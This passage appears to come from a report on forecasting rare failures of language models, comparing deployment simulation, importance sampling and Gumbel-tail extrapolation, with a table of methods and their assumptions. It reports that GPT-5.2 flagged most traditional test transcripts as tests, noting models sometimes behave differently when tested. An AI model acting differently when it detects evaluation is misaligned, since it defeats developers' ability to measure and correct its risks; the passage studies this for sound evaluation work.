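The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging for forecasts based on recent traffic, at least between similar models. However, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's, but they did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

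Using real conversations also helps because models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to the rate for real conversations. RareTrap's strings of tokens might look even less like ordinary use than traditional tests do.

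Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which would be importance sampling on real traffic. They have not yet tested this.

### Requirements and assumptions

The table compares these approaches with the Gumbel-tail method.

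| Method | Access to the model | Does testing produce failures? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling, including deployment simulation | outputs | yes, at their natural rate | test queries resemble those in deployment |
| Importance sampling over outputs | weights, to build an altered version | yes, many | the altered model covers every important kind of failure |
| Learned distribution of inputs | outputs | yes, many | failures concentrate on a few features of the input |
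| Splitting over queries | outputs | yes, increasingly severe ones | severity rises gradually |
| Activation extrapolation | internal states | not necessarily | parts of the internal state are independent |
| Blending with a less safe model | token probabilities of both models | yes, mostly from the blends | the logarithm of the failure rate stays on a line |
| Gumbel-tail extrapolation | token probabilities or outputs | not necessarily | the tail of the elicitation scores stays straight |

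Producing failures on purpose lets a developer read them, check the judge and train the model against them. It can be dangerous when testing an agent, because deleting files or attacking a website does real damage even during a test, whereas harmful text can stay on a secure computer. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the agent's tools in a separate experiment with 120,000 coding sessions. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and other records, a model asked to pick the real session out of two was right only about half the time.

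The methods also measure different things. Importance sampling over outputs estimates the elicitation probability of a query the tester already has. Deployment simulation estimates the average failure rate across traffic, and sampling one reply per conversation reveals little about the riskiest query. RareTrap and the method of Kim and colleagues explore unseen queries, but only from a distribution the tester has defined. None of these methods measures the riskiest query that real users will send next month.

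For that, a tester still has to extrapolate but can start from better measurements, which don't need to be very precise. In the earlier worked forecast, doubling all ten of the top probabilities would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 18% to about 25%, while a single unusually risky query raised it to 54%. Measuring more queries roughly is therefore often better than measuring fewer precisely. With the same budget, a tester can measure 1,000 queries with an error of 20% or 10,000 with an error of about 63%, and the larger test shortens the extrapolation by a factor of ten. This works only if the true probabilities differ by much more than the measurement error. Otherwise, the top-ranked queries will mostly be those whose probabilities were overestimated by chance.
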